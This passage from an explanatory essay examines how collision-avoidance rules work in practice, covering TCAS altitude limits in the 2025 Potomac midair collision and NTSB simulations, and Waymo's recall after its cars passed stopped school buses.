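Pilots have a written rule for the same conflict. In its manual, PSA Airlines, which operated that airliner, instructs crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the flight.

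Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that the change to TCAS fixed one specific case, and that making the logic robust in general requires a new design. The European simulations described earlier give this some support. When one of two pilots ignored the advisory, ACAS Xa did much better than version 7.1, which already included the fix. However, Überlingen also involved several failures in air traffic control, which a better advisory would not have fixed.

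### Washington: a warning without an instruction

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

The jet was approaching one runway when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 crossed a helicopter route along the east bank of the river. A helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The Black Hawk was above that maximum, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level.

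The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice reported the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, but the crew had not positively identified it. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked those words.

At almost the same moment, 19 seconds before impact, the jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". This was a traffic advisory, which prompts pilots to look for another aircraft but doesn't tell them how to avoid it. The airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and the pilots were busy lining up with the runway in the dark. They saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

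TCAS issued no resolution advisory because a written rule blocks these advisories below 900 feet above the ground in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. The investigators concluded that the system worked as designed. They also thought the crew would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory.

The rule made sense when it was written, because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were setting off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these false alarms, but nobody revised the limits. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the board, describes the limits as a trade-off to keep nuisance alerts down. The designers had chosen the weights once, based on the sensors they had, and written the result as a rule.

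When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots for the altitude at which TCAS blocks resolution advisories, only one answered correctly. A crew who don't know that altitude may take the absence of a resolution advisory as a sign that the danger is small.

The NTSB lists the limitations of the alerting systems as a contributing factor, not as part of the probable cause. The probable cause includes a helicopter route that ran too close to an approach path, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on earlier warnings, and heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye. It also includes an overloaded control tower, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Collision avoidance was the last of many layers of protection, and most of the others had already failed.

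### The same encounter with different equipment

At the investigators' request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different collision avoidance systems and altitude limits. For each combination, it ran at least 100 simulations, varying the errors in the measured positions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories. They obeyed an initial resolution advisory after 5 seconds and a follow-up resolution advisory after 3 seconds.

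| Lowest altitude for advisories in descent | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| 900 feet (current) | No resolution advisory | No resolution advisory, but a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier |
| 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 65% lower | Risk more than 90% lower |

The percentages compare each system with TCAS II at its current limit. They show the effects of the written rule and the optimised table separately, which accident evidence rarely does. Replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa still produces no resolution advisory in this encounter, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. Changing only the limit removes most of the risk, and changing both the limit and the system removes more.

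If the reductions were exactly 65% and 90%, 35 of every 100 near collisions would remain with TCAS II and 10 with ACAS Xa. The optimised table would prevent about 70% of the near collisions left after the change to the rule. This is only a rough estimate of the table's contribution, because the 65% and 90% figures are lower bounds.

The newer system gave its traffic advisory earlier, and this gain did not depend on satellite positions, since the helicopter was not broadcasting its own. The value of the earlier advisory is uncertain, because the simulated pilots did not respond to it and real pilots would still have had to find a dark helicopter against city lights, with 27 seconds to do so instead of 19.

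The laboratory also simulated a helicopter equipped with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development. This cut the risk by more than 50% without any change to the jet's equipment. ACAS Xr also has an altitude limit, 200 feet, below which it stops issuing alerts, so it issued none in some of the runs. The laboratory expects a much larger benefit if the limit is lowered to 100 feet.

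### How low the limit can go

These figures apply to one encounter, because the simulations varied the position errors but not the basic paths of the two aircraft. Since every run began with a real conflict, the simulations could not show how often a lower limit would trigger advisories when there was no conflict.

Traffic records from the airport show that from October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, without a collision. TCAS issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. If a lower limit led to an extra advisory in one in twenty of those 390 encounters, the monthly number of advisories would more than double. A pilot who receives a climb advisory just before landing has to abandon the landing, which adds traffic to a busy airport.

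After the accident, the standards body RTCA set up a group to study lower limits for ACAS Xa. Rorie and Sadler presented 11 scenarios to 12 airline and business-jet pilots for this group and reported the results in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (2026). The proposed limits were 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. All 12 pilots wanted the current limits changed and said they would have followed the advisories shown. Of the 11 who suggested a limit for approaches, seven chose 500 feet and three chose 300 feet or lower.

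The pilots' main worry was nuisance alerts. One comment was that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster". The study included no nuisance alerts, and Rorie and Sadler acknowledge that the recent accident made the pilots especially aware of the benefits of low-altitude advisories. The study is therefore good evidence that pilots would accept a justified advisory near the ground, but it provides little evidence of how they would react to frequent unjustified ones.

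A limit of 500 feet might not have helped in Washington. An aircraft on a 3-degree approach at 130 knots descends about 11.5 feet per second, so the jet would have been just below 500 feet when its traffic advisory sounded. ACAS Xa would have issued that advisory 8 seconds earlier, at about 590 feet. In one of Rorie and Sadler's scenarios, the climb advisory comes 10 seconds after the traffic advisory. With the same interval, the jet's climb advisory would have been due at about 470 feet, where the 500-foot limit would have blocked it. This calculation is too rough to be conclusive, but it shows why the 90% reduction for a 300-foot limit does not apply to the proposal.

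The pilots also pointed out that if an aircraft descends through the limit during a resolution advisory, the advisory disappears, which can give the impression that the danger has passed. They recommended keeping an active advisory in force below the limit. This would add protection without creating new alerts close to the ground, and it resembles the release condition that stops a car's backup from handing control back too early.

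### Deployment and regulation

RTCA completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025. Until then, Boeing and Airbus would not install the system because they could not certify it for European airspace. When the NTSB's report appeared in January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in use, and nobody sold one for the type of jet in the accident.

The FAA stopped approving new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing designs indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch. So at the time of the report, the optimised system had no accident record, good or bad. The evidence for it came from simulations, proofs and flight tests, while TCAS II had been in service for decades.

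The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and a retrofit on existing ones. It also asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits and, if they prove safe, require them across the fleet. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the FAA said in replies published in May 2026 that it would update its standards and might revise the altitudes. It did not commit to requiring ACAS X before finishing the standards work. In September the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*).

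Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions that others broadcast. An aircraft can have it without ACAS X. The investigators calculated that a cockpit display using such data, together with radar positions relayed from the ground, would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. It would also have announced the helicopter's direction and distance. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that congressional leaders reached a deal in December 2026 on a bill that would require ADS-B In by 2031. A House bill, as amended in March, would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and benefits of changing the altitude limits, according to a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2026).

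Written procedures changed fastest. Within seven weeks of the accident, the FAA had removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts. It later suspended the practice of letting pilots keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by eye in most controlled airspace. The aviation news service AIN (2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the suspension was more effective than redrawing charts.

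This replaces a pilot's judgement with a fixed minimum distance. Around Washington, the standard minimum is 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The NTSB expected that applying it at all times would probably force controllers to hold helicopters and send some airliners around for another approach, adding to the controllers' workload. The new procedure therefore needs monitoring too. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* reports that a senator asked about a near miss that happened in California after the change, and that Bedford did not yet know its cause.

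### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Operators can change a driverless fleet's software much faster than an airline fleet's. In 2025, one such change led Waymo's cars to break a rule the company had already built into them.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

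Another of the software's aims was to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Both aims had existed for some time without causing cars to move on while waiting for a school bus. This behaviour first appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

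The engineers had thus left a conflict between two aims unresolved, and a change to a different component exposed it. The filing does not specify whether the planner used weights, ranked rules or a learned model, and the same fault could occur in any of them. For example, a weighted planner could penalize obstruction more than passing the bus, and a rule-based one could rank the rule about obstruction above the rule about passing the bus. Testing each pair of aims for conflicts might have revealed the problem, but only if the tests included a school bus that the software also treated as a priority vehicle.

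The remedy amounts to setting a priority between the two aims, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. The first known event was on 22 September, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The correction took eight weeks from the first known event, whereas the altitude limits in TCAS have not changed since engineers first set them. But the ability to update a whole fleet quickly also allowed the faulty release to reach the road.

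The filing reports 12 police citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo notes that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars passed the buses. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of collisions is weak statistical evidence of safety. The 12 citations and the first event, which led to no citation, make at least 13 passes, and 13 passes without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in five passes.

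### A human check that gave the wrong answer

The problem continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation continues.

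Remote assistance is an independent check in that a person uses their own judgement to review what the software has detected. In this case the car was already acting correctly, and the check reversed that. Like a controller's confidence, an outside answer that can release the car from a safety rule needs to be at least as reliable as the rule.

Waymo could require a second confirmation before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped until the bus moves. The second option would leave cars stuck behind parked buses and false detections, so the amount of delay depends on how often the software makes such mistakes.

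Another recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems, whose software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Tota expects a new weight profile to be enough for construction zones, among other situations. But a car can enter a closed zone either because it fails to recognise the closure or because it gives the closure too little weight, and a new weight profile would correct only the second fault.

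### Why fleet records rarely isolate the planner

A crash rate per million miles measures a whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of routes, remote staff and software. If the rate falls after an update, the planner may have improved, or the company may have moved more of its cars to quieter streets. Even Waymo's correction for school buses came with other changes to how its cars behave around the buses, so a drop in illegal passes after November would not show how much the new priority had contributed.

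Counts of violations also need a denominator. Nineteen illegal passes are a rate of 19% if the cars met 100 stopped school buses, but 0.19% if they met 10,000. Human drivers break the same law, and five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident, so a fair comparison needs the number of encounters for both groups. Citations also depend on enforcement. A district that puts cameras on more of its buses will record more violations even if nobody drives differently.

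Successful overrides are harder still to count, because they leave no crash to report. A low crash rate can result from a good planner that seldom needs its safeguards or a poor one that needs them every day. To tell which, outsiders would need the operator to publish how often the checking layer rejected the planner's choice and what the car did instead.

In the simulated comparison of planners described earlier, removing the collision check and emergency stop more than doubled the number of collisions. An operator could not responsibly repeat that experiment on public roads, but it could replay recorded encounters in simulation with the old or new weights and the override on or off, as Lincoln Laboratory did with the altitude limit for Washington. Replays have limits, since other drivers might have reacted differently to a different action. They would still provide more evidence about weights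 and rules than a crash total does, because only one component changes at a time.
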